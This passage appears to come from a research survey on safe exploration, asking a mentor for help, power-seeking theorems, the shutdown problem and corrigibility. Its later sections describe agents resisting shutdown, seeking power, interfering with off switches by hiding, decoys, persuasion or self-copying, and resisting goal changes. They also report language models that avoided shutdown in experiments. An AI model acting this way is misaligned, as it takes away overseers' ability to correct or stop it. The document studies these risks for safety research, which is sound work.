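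No algorithm can guarantee this if some mistakes are permanent. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two actions. Action a earns a reward of 1 at every step. Action b leads to a trap, where the reward is 0 forever, whatever the agent does. In a second environment, the effects of a and b are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses all future reward.

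Most theory avoids this problem. Some theorems require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and others assume that it returns to a starting position after each episode. A third approach compares the agent only with the best policy from its current state, so earlier disasters don't count. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, object that a self-driving car can't compensate for a crash by driving well afterwards.

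Under these assumptions, an agent can safely keep trying every action. If there are traps, doing so will eventually kill it. Suppose b is the fatal action, and the agent picks between a and b at random on 1% of its steps and otherwise picks a. It has a 0.5% chance of picking b on each step, so its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is less than 1%.

Exploring less over time may not help. If the agent picks b with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, its chance of surviving through step t is also 1/(t + 1), which approaches zero. With a probability of 1/(t + 1)², it survives forever half the time, but only by never trying b, so it never learns whether b is the better action.

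### Asymptotic optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined a standard of performance that ignores past disasters. After a history h, let V*(h) be the most discounted reward that any policy could still expect, and let V(h) be what the agent's own policy can expect, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

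V*(h) − V(h) approaches 0 with probability 1

as the history gets longer. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far approaches 0. For example, suppose one slot machine pays out two-thirds of the time and another one-third. A strongly optimal agent's probability of choosing the better machine has to approach 1. A weakly optimal agent can keep making deliberate bad choices, as long as they become a negligible share of the total.

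An agent in a trap meets the standard automatically, because no policy could do better from there. The standard is demanding because it covers every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. In one such environment, the agent earns a reward only by correctly stating whether the current step number is prime. In another, the rules change after a trillion steps.

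Lattimore and Hutter showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) proved that an agent that sometimes acts at random can meet this standard, by constructing one called Inq. The more Inq expects to learn from a series of actions, the more likely it is to try them. Like the boxed agent's requests for help, its exploration becomes rarer as it learns. Theorists still use the standard. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proves that an agent that predicts future reward without a world-model meets an approximate version of it.

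### Every event happens or becomes inaccessible

A year after introducing Inq, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that asymptotically optimal agents are eventually destroyed or incapacitated. The theorem relies on an assumption they call No Heaven, that in the true environment the agent's expected future reward never approaches the maximum of 1. The agent may still earn the maximum on single steps, even infinitely often. The assumption is needed because an agent that could already expect nearly the maximum forever could stop exploring and still be asymptotically optimal, though Inq and the other known agents of this kind would keep exploring.

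The theorem states that for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it to happen or reach a point where it is inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognizable kind of situation keeps recurring in which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise, the event has become inaccessible.

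An example with two buttons shows why. The green button earns 0.5 per step, and the red button destroys the agent, leaving it with a reward of 0 forever. The agent has only ever pressed green, so its experience also fits an environment in which the red button brings a reward of 1 forever. The standard requires it to do well in that environment too, where never pressing red would mean earning 0.5 forever when 1 was available. The agent therefore has to press red eventually, and in the real environment this destroys it. The destroyed agent still counts as optimal under the standard, because every policy now earns 0.

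The general proof works the same way:

1. Suppose the agent takes some action only seven times in a situation that keeps recurring.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the agent takes that action an eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward forever.
3. Because the agent never takes the action an eighth time, it would see and do exactly the same things in both environments.
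4. In the second environment, the agent could get a value of 1 every time the situation recurs, but by the No Heaven assumption its actual value stays below 1. The gap never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.
5. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore take every action infinitely often in every such situation. By induction, the same is true of every plan of a fixed length.
6. If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least ε of causing the event, the chance that n attempts all fail to cause it is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

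Even a small risk becomes a near certainty when it is repeated often enough. If each attempt at a plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent, the agent survives 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time and 5,000 attempts less than 1% of the time.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent acting in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability to become unable to destroy itself. They compare this to mental hospitals, which have to restrict even pens. The theorem is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, because opportunities for destruction may keep arising as long as they don't make up a steady share of the agent's time.

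The theorem applies to every event, including taking control from people and finding the first cure for a disease. If opportunities for both keep recurring, the agent eventually does both. The pessimistic agent described earlier also fails to distinguish between the cure and the takeover, but it errs in the opposite direction, since it probably leaves every simple unprecedented event to its mentor.

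### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that one very strong standard of capability is incompatible with safety in a dangerous world. It sets no limit on how long it takes for destruction to occur, so an asymptotically optimal agent might run safely for longer than anybody needs it. It also doesn't apply to agents that meet only a weaker standard.

A Bayesian agent that simply maximizes expected reward may stop exploring when the risk is no longer worth it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always earns 0.5. Another either earns 0 forever or earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent has a discount factor of 0.9 and initially thinks the second action has a 50% chance of never earning 1 and a 25% chance of earning 1 already. Trying it once at the first step is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45, or about 0.59, compared with 0.5 for the first action.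 But if the agent tries it at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that it will ever earn 1 falls to one in 103. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying the second action and will never find out if it starts earning 1 at step 200.

Cohen summarized the theorem on the forum LessWrong in *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. Wei Dai asked in the comments why researchers shouldn't simply adopt this Bayesian standard. Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. The Bayesian agent makes a better trade-off between learning and safety than an asymptotically optimal one, but not necessarily the right one.

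Later work supports this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI, an idealized Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, may never learn to act optimally if it starts with a bad prior. Thompson sampling can fix this by having the agent repeatedly pick a world-model at random, according to the current weights, and act for a while as if it were true. But it also makes the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, which brings back the danger of irreversible mistakes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a pessimistic agent instead. Once this agent has learned to expect high rewards, it avoids novel situations where it can't rule out low ones, and it never starts exploring by itself.

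Another reader on LessWrong pointed out that people don't need to prepare for every computable universe, because they know the laws of physics won't change tomorrow. Cohen agreed that this helps, but answered that more realistic uncertainty still forces a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

Rohin Shah thought that some exploration can be safe. A person trying a new food doesn't know whether it will taste good but is confident that it isn't poisonous. An agent with a good world-model could likewise explore where it is unsure about the reward but sure that it will do no permanent harm. SOOPER's race car explored in roughly this way. The approach requires the agent to know already which actions might be irreversible, which is the hard part in the case of takeover.

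Designers can also make the environment safe. A chess program can try every legal move, because a lost game doesn't affect the next one. Cohen and colleagues observe that parents do something similar for children, who may break an arm while exploring but shouldn't be able to break their necks. By adulthood, the children should know enough to recognize which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate.

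### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen thinks that agents shouldn't explore at all, and that a trusted person should explore for them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that follows this rule. Like the boxed agent, Mentee is more likely to hand over control the more it expects to learn, but it considers handing over for one step, two steps and so on instead of for a whole episode. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

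Mentee also has the boxed agent's long-run guarantees. It asks for help less and less often, and its expected reward eventually at least matches what the mentor would get from the same position. Both guarantees assume that Mentee's prior includes the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that its horizon doesn't keep growing.

The mentor makes exploration safe, but Mentee can still destroy itself by taking an action it wrongly expects to earn a high reward. The performance guarantee does not rule this out, because it compares Mentee with how the mentor would do from Mentee's current position. A Mentee that had fallen into a trap would still satisfy the guarantee. The pessimistic agent is better protected against such errors.

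Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Some cells held dispensers, which gave a reward of 1 with 75% probability. Others held traps, and entering one gave a reward of −30 at every step from then on. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq. All three of those agents explored until they fell into traps. Mentee asked for help on 6.7% of steps. The mentor wandered at random and was easy to beat, so the result is only weak evidence that Mentee could surpass a skilled person. It does show that a mentor who knows only what to avoid can provide enough help.

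### An advisor who sometimes acts optimally

Kosoy proves a stronger guarantee for a simpler kind of environment. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or delegate the step to an advisor. The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- The advisor never takes an action that lowers the reward attainable in the long run, such as entering a trap.
- The advisor takes an optimal action with a probability greater than some fixed ε.

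The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action must be safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. If not, the agent delegates to the advisor. It drops hypotheses that become very unlikely, since otherwise a far-fetched one could make it delegate forever.

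For long horizons, the agent's average regret is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Making the horizon 10,000 times longer therefore divides the limit on average regret by 10, while the total number of delegations rises only about 10-fold. These limits also depend on the number of hypotheses, and the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions.

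Regret here compares the agent with the best possible policy, so the agent can do much better than its advisor. Suppose there are 100 actions, all safe, and one earns 1 while the rest earn 0.5. An advisor who chooses among them at random still meets both conditions if ε is below 1%. The advisor averages 0.505, while the agent's average approaches 1.

The conditions are poorly suited to the problem of takeover because they define a trap by its effect on reward. If seizing control brings the most reward, it is the optimal policy, not a trap. A trustworthy advisor would never begin a takeover and so would violate the second condition. The agent would still have reason to avoid actions the advisor would never take, but the theorem would no longer guarantee nearly optimal reward.

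### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Outside simple games, an agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it can't just check what its mentor did last time. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that generalizes from similar situations. At each step, the agent receives n numbers describing its situation and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these probabilities over all steps. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does.

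Their central assumption is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If the agent uses the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x, its probability of avoiding catastrophe differs from what it would be with the mentor's action for x by at most

L × (the distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly right for a 3.1 mm spot.

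Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for advice less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and each section has its own correct action, unrelated to the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times gets no advice about at least 9,000 sections. If it guesses between two actions in those sections, it is wrong about 450,000 times. With L = 1, each wrong guess has an average risk of one in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over all the steps is about one in 77,000. A mentor who always acts correctly would face no risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the chance of catastrophe approaches 1 for any algorithm whose share of steps spent asking approaches zero.

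The situation improves if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, meaning that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and the class meets one of the standard mathematical conditions for learnability. The agent usually takes the action it predicts the mentor would take, based on occasional requests for help. But it asks again if the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which it asked for help and the mentor took that action. Learning from the mentor keeps wrong predictions rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps each one from being very dangerous.

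In 2024 the researchers left open whether such an agent could also earn a high reward when it gets only one attempt. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that it can. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have collected from the same starting point. Under this comparison, unlike under Mentee's guarantee, an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided gets no credit for doing as well as possible from there.

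The proof uses the fact that the agent never sees how likely a catastrophe is. Its behaviour therefore can't depend on what counts as one, and the same limit on risk holds for every definition that satisfies the similarity assumption. If a catastrophe is defined as any move into worse states than the mentor would have reached, low risk implies high reward. As with the pessimistic agent's safety theorem, nobody has to define takeover in advance. But harmless and dangerous situations must have very different descriptions. If the description barely changed when people could no longer switch the agent off, the similarity assumption could fail in the cases that matter most.

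If the agent runs for T steps and each situation is described by n numbers, three quantities shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)): the share of steps on which the agent asks for help, its average loss of reward compared with the mentor, and the total extra risk of catastrophe. Halving them takes 16 times as many steps when n is one and about 4 million times as many when n is ten, and a realistic description might need far more than ten numbers. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, though they suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognizing an unfamiliar situation, and nobody knows how to build a system that does so.

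### Whether the mentor's knowledge is a ceiling

Plaut and colleagues' agent cannot do much better than its mentor. It learns only from the mentor's actions and ignores the rewards it receives, so it cannot discover that some other action would be better.

Kosoy's agent has a higher ceiling, because its advisor only has to take the best action occasionally. The agent can also combine such actions into plans that the advisor would almost never complete. If the advisor takes the best action 10% of the time, it would complete a 20-step plan of best actions with probability 10⁻²⁰, but the agent can learn to carry out the plan reliably. It can't discover a useful action that the advisor would never take. Combining actions could be dangerous if every step of a takeover seemed ordinary to the advisor, who might then take any of them without recognizing where they led.

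Mentee has no such ceiling. If its world-model predicts a high reward, it can take an action that its mentor never would, which might lead to a medical discovery. But the mentor's knowledge protects Mentee only while the mentor chooses the actions. When Mentee does something it hasn't seen the mentor do, its safety depends on whether its world-model generalizes correctly. Cohen and colleagues knew of no guarantee for general environments that was stronger than matching a mentor without dooming the agent, and they proposed looking for one.

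## Long-term goals, power and shutdown

An agent that surpasses its mentor carries out some plans that nobody has shown it, so its safety depends on which plans serve its goals. Many researchers expect that gaining power and avoiding shutdown would serve nearly every long-term goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. Money, computing power and continued operation help with most things that take years, whether the aim is to cure a disease or to keep a camera reading high. If this idea is right, an agent that pursues long-term goals well will usually have some reason to resist people, even if its goals seem harmless.

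### A tree with an off switch

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) developed the first formal theory of this tendency in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fix an environment and count the reward functions for which each action is optimal. Each reward function assigns a reward to every state, and the agent collects that reward at each step it spends in that state.

Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hall. Shutting down leads to a single state, Off, which the agent can never leave. The hall leads to three rooms, and the agent can stay in any of them forever:

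- Start → Off
- Start → Hall → Room A, Room B or Room C

Suppose the rewards for Off (shutdown) and the three rooms are 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. An agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future goes wherever the reward is 4, since one step in the hall makes no difference in the long run. Of the 24 possible orders, 6 put the 4 at Off and 18 put it in a room, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for three-quarters of these reward functions.

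The argument works for any numbers. If a reward function makes shutting down optimal, swapping the rewards of Off and room A makes going to room A optimal. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a counterpart that favours avoiding it, so avoiding it is optimal for at least half of the reordered versions of any reward function. Turner and colleagues prove this for finite environments with at least one other state where the agent can stay. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, raises the share to at least three-quarters in a small example. In the tree above, adding the swaps with rooms B and C also raises it to at least three-quarters.

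Turner and colleagues define a state's power as roughly the reward an agent could obtain from there, averaged over many possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, Off has a power of 1/2 and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the largest of three such numbers. Here, the action that suits most goals also leads to more power, but this isn't always true. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions.

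In this tree, the tendency to avoid shutdown appears only when the agent looks far enough ahead to take the rooms into account. An agent with γ = 0 compares only the reward at Off with the reward in the hall. Swapping the two rewards shows that each choice is optimal for equally many reward functions.

The shutdown result assumes that the agent fully observes the state of its environment, acts optimally and maximizes average reward. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains a related result that holds at any discount rate, but only if one of two actions leads to a region that contains a copy of the region the other leads to. Real environments rarely have such exact symmetry.

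The theorems also don't show that power-seeking harms anyone. Entering the hall takes nothing from people, and a helpful agent would have as much reason to do it as a dangerous one. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet understand when policies that seek power in their sense tend to disempower others.

### From random goals to trained agents

The most common objection is that trained agents are not optimal policies for random goals. The theorem counts every reordering of the rewards equally, but designers choose rewards deliberately and could put the reward of 4 at Off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

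*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, extends the argument to agents in situations they never met in training. Suppose an agent has learned some reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training, and that all such functions are equally likely. Training doesn't constrain the rewards of unfamiliar states, so the swapping argument applies to them. If the agent can either shut down or reach any of 99 states it can keep returning to, each reward function that favours shutdown has 99 equally likely counterparts that don't. The agent then has at most a 1% chance of preferring shutdown, provided its discount factor is close enough to 1.

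The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one, and an agent that has honoured many shutdown requests will probably honour one in a new situation. This is a good reply to the claim that training reveals nothing about unfamiliar states, but it doesn't show which lesson the agent has learned. Honouring requests in training also fits a policy of honouring them only when resistance would fail, much as past camera readings fit two hypotheses about where reward comes from.

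Experiments with language models have not settled the matter. Thorstad discusses one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown lowered the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply, so confusion about the instructions seems to explain much of the behaviour. The experiments tested 2025 models on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about how newer agents with long-term goals would behave.

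### The odds of success and the alternatives

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that having a use for power isn't enough to give an agent an incentive to take over. The incentive also depends on how likely a takeover is to succeed and on what the agent can get without one. If success is worth S to the agent, failure is worth F, the best alternative is worth A and the probability of success is p, then the agent has a takeover incentive only if

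pS + (1 − p)F > A.

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI and a failed one is worth 0. If the AI's best alternative is worth 0.5, attempting a takeover has a higher expected value only if the chance of success is above 50%. If the alternative is worth 0.95, the chance has to be above 95%. Turner's theorem doesn't include this comparison, because avoiding shutdown always works in the tree.

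The values also depend on everything the agent cares about. Thorstad notes that agents may have several goals, and that an existential catastrophe would set back many of them. An agent that wants to cure diseases and also wants people to flourish might value a successful takeover less than ordinary work.

Designers can weaken an agent's incentive to take over without making it less capable, by guarding against takeover or by making cooperation more rewarding. But a more capable agent is more likely to succeed at takeover, so it may acquire the incentive despite these measures, even if its goals haven't changed.

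### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Turner and colleagues ask which goals favour avoiding shutdown. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asks what any competent agent would do about an off button if its preferences met some general conditions. He wants an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

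His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Suppose the agent values continued operation at 10 and shutdown at 4, and expects people to press the button with probability 50%. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 7. If interfering can lower the probability to 10%, prevention has an expected value of 9.4, so the agent interferes. If it valued shutdown more than continued operation, it would try to get the button pressed instead. The theorem requires the agent to plan at least one step ahead, to prefer better chances of outcomes it likes, and to have no preference about interfering with the button for its own sake. The agent's preferences must also be consistent in some ways. For example, it can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

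Training an agent to dislike interfering with shutdown would break one of these conditions, but Thornley doubts that anyone could rely on such training. An agent could interfere by hiding its behaviour, building a decoy button, persuading people not to press the real one or copying itself to another server. It might learn to dislike only the methods that came up in training, or its dislike might be too weak to stop it from taking an unusually good opportunity.

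Thorstad objects that the theorem omits what an agent learns from being asked to shut down. The request is evidence that people expect something bad to happen if the agent continues, and an agent that cares about that outcome may then prefer to shut down. He compares such an agent to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. This helps with agents that partly share people's goals, but not with the agent that maximizes a camera reading, because a shutdown request gives that agent no reason to expect a lower reading unless people can still interfere.

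The second theorem shows why an agent can't easily avoid having a preference about the button. Suppose an agent can discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long life, which gives 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. Suppose also that it always prefers more facts when the time of shutdown is fixed. If it is indifferent between a short life with three facts and a long life with three, it must prefer a long life with four facts to the short life with three. By the same reasoning, it can be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life, so it is indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. In the other 30, it prefers one of the two lifespans, so it may have a reason to prevent or cause shutdown.

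The third theorem concerns patience. Thornley suggests that a minimally useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step to discovering 50 at the first. Such an agent will give up 50 facts at the first step to prevent shutdown at the second, if it discovers nothing after shutdown and doesn't care about shutdown in itself. An agent with a discount factor of 0.5 values 101 facts at the second step as much as 50.5 at the first, so it would give up at most 50. A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.9, would give up at most 90.

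The amount an agent would give up to avoid shutdown grows much faster with its patience when shutdown would end a long future. Suppose the agent would otherwise discover one fact per step forever, starting with the next step. With a discount factor of γ, that future is worth γ/(1 − γ) facts now, which is 9 for γ = 0.9, 99 for γ = 0.99 and 999 for γ = 0.999. Similarly, a more patient agent that prefers shutdown will give up more to cause it. Thornley concludes that heavier discounting, the remedy behind short horizons, makes an agent less useful while reducing what it will give up to influence shutdown. Discounting prevents the agent from interfering with the shutdown button only if interference always requires giving up more than the agent is willing to.

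Thornley's own proposal drops a condition called completeness, which the second and third theorems require. If a complete agent doesn't prefer either of two options, it must be indifferent between them, so any small improvement to one makes the agent prefer that one. An incomplete agent can instead have a gap, where it still has no preference after one option improves slightly. For example, a person may have no preference between a holiday by the sea and one in the mountains, and still have none if the seaside hotel cuts its price by a dollar.

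### Preferences only between equal lifespans

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have such gaps between any two trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until shutdown. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A POST agent prefers five facts to four if shutdown comes at the same time in both cases, but no number of extra facts makes it prefer a longer trajectory to a shorter one. If its action determines the length, it chooses a length at random and then does as well as it can within that length.

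Real actions usually affect only the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies a rule for such cases. When two options X and Y make the same finite set of lengths possible, the agent chooses X if

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length l, and the sum runs over all the possible lengths. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear, so the agent gains nothing by changing them.

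Suppose an agent that leaves its shutdown button alone is equally likely to get a short trajectory, worth 6, or a long one, worth 10. Interfering with the button raises the chance of the long trajectory to 90% but uses up resources, which lowers the values to 5 and 9. An ordinary maximizer interferes, because its expected utility rises from 8 to 8.6. A POST agent leaves the button alone, because it ignores how likely each length is and compares 6 + 10 with 5 + 9.

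### Training agents to be neutral about length

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* introduced a way to train such agents and tested it on simple ones. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, applied it to neural networks. An agent collects coins on a small grid until shutdown, and can press a button that delays the shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times in a row without remembering its earlier choices. In round i, a coin of value c earns

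λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number below 1, k is the number of available lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen its current length, and m is the most coin value that it could collect in that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. If the agent has chosen the long one eight times in ten rounds, choosing it again multiplies the reward by 0.73, while choosing the short one multiplies it by 1.37. Since the agent can't remember its choices, the best it can do is pick each length half the time.

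Cullen and colleagues report two scores. Usefulness is the fraction of available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, and its maximum is 1 when there are two lengths. The language models answered multiple-choice questions about tasks of different lengths. Results for these models come from the updated version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. For the coin collectors, which used two standard algorithms, the table compares the new training with ordinary training. For the language models, it compares the new training with the original model. All scores are for tasks not used in training.

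| System | Usefulness without | Usefulness with | Neutrality without | Neutrality with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin collector (PPO) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Coin collector (A2C) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

The coin collectors became more neutral and, by this measure, more useful. Ordinary agents did better on the grids they trained on, so Cullen and colleagues suspect that random choices kept the new agents from fitting those grids too closely.

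They also tested whether the language models would pay to delay shutdown, using questions like the example of 6 and 10 above. The average probability of paying fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. Paying was Qwen's most likely answer on 59% of questions before training and on less than 1% after, so the training nearly eliminated the behaviour if Qwen always gives its most probable answer. If it instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, a 30% chance of paying means it would still pay at least once in ten independent opportunities about 97% of the time. In an earlier test, a smaller model chose to influence a human overseer 91% of the time before the training and 47% of the time after.

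### What neutrality costs

The usefulness score does not capture the main loss of capability. Suppose an agent can reach a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or delay shutdown and reach one worth 4. An ordinary agent always collects 4. A perfectly neutral agent collects 2 half the time and 4 half the time, averaging 3, yet it receives the maximum usefulness score of 1. Thorstad points out that the loss has no limit, because the agent still chooses the short trajectory half the time however much the longer one offers. If the second coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would average 501. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the total value of coins collected would be closer to what people mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximized it would have to prefer longer trajectories.

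Thornley argues that POST agents can still be useful because they act like maximizers that are certain they can't change when they will shut down. A person with that belief about death might still work on long projects but wouldn't bother with a seat belt. The agent can likewise work on a long project, but it won't use any resources to make sure it survives to finish it. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, a delivery robot won't go out of its way to recharge. The proposal therefore rules out some useful precautions along with resistance to being shut down by people. Designers could reduce the loss by having people or other machines take those precautions.

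Rubi Hudson (2025) points out another problem in *Corrigibility Transformation*: such an agent can treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the command has a 0.01% chance of failing. Saving its work is worth 10 if the command succeeds and nothing if it fails. Preparing to continue is worth 5 if the command succeeds and 6 if it fails. If the agent's utilities give the two lengths equal weight, it values saving its work at 10 and preparing to continue at 11. It therefore prepares to continue, although this roughly halves the expected value.

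POST also removes only part of the takeover incentive. The agent won't sacrifice anything to postpone shutdown, but it may still gather resources or seize its reward if this improves its results for every shutdown time it considers possible. A reply in the comments on *Towards Shutdownable Agents* concedes that POST by itself doesn't prevent an agent from creating other agents, which might resist shutdown. The reply adds that a POST agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its actions from people who might shut it down, so they would probably notice.

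### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent may also resist changes to its goal, because being given a different one would set back its present goal much as being replaced would. It may also want to change its own goal by rewriting the program that calculates its reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, examines agents that judge every plan by their current reward function. If that function gives an agent a reward of 1 for each rock it collects, rewriting the function to return a million at every step would not get it any more rocks, so the agent has no reason to do it.

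However, such an agent may have a reason to stop people from changing its function. Suppose it can collect ten rocks a day for two days, but tonight its user will change the function to reward diamonds. If the agent expects to collect diamonds tomorrow, it counts only today's ten rocks. If it avoids the user, it can collect eight rocks today and ten tomorrow, for a total of 18. In a similar example from Everitt and colleagues, the optimal agent avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.

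A second version plans as if its future self will follow the current function even if the user changes it. This agent expects 20 rocks if it meets the user and 18 if it hides, so it doesn't hide. This removes the incentive to preserve the function, but the agent now plans with a false assumption. It might spend half of today building a machine that doubles tomorrow's rocks, expecting 5 + 20 = 25, even though the machine will be useless once the user changes the function. An agent that took the change into account could have prepared to collect diamonds.

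Neither version removes the incentive to take over the camera unless designers can write a function that evaluates the world instead of the camera's reading.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson uses a similar hypothetical to make agents accept changes to their goals, including shutdown. His corrigibility transformation ("corrigible" means open to correction) can start from almost any goal. It lets the agent refuse, without penalty, updates sent through an approved channel. It then replaces the agent's reward with a prediction of how well each action would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates, and adds a small bonus for accepting them.

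Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target, but the direct path crosses a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. The agent can detour to disable the tile, which reduces its reward by 1. The values below assume a bonus of 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct path, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Direct path, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
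| Detour, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Detour, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent takes the direct path and accepts shutdown if a request comes. It has no reason to make the detour, because the prediction already assumes that it can refuse without giving anything up. It also has no reason to trigger a request, because it earns the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not one arrives.

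Hudson's new agent considers only its immediate reward, like an agent trained with MONA, but that reward is a forecast covering the original horizon. The agent makes this forecast itself, whereas MONA relies on an overseer's judgment, so Hudson's agent can carry out an excellent plan that no overseer would understand.

Hudson proves that, until the first update request, the transformed agent can expect as much of the original reward as the old agent would have collected. Hudson adds that it may do even better than an agent that can't refuse updates without using resources, because it doesn't spend resources on preventing them. The theorem assumes that the agent predicts accurately, that the original goal places no value on the agent's goal staying the same, and that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its hidden goals. After a shutdown, the transformed agent earns less than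 an agent that refused, but people presumably wanted the shutdown.

The equality also means that the new agent takes the same actions as the old one would if it could refuse updates freely, so it keeps every takeover incentive that has nothing to do with updates. If the best way to keep a camera reading high is to seize enough resources to protect the camera, the new agent will start doing that too. It will stop if people ask through the approved channel, but they have to notice in time. Hudson acknowledges that an agent could do significant damage before anyone sends a request, or could prevent requests as an unintended side effect. The agent also has no reason not to disable the channel if doing so has no downside for it.

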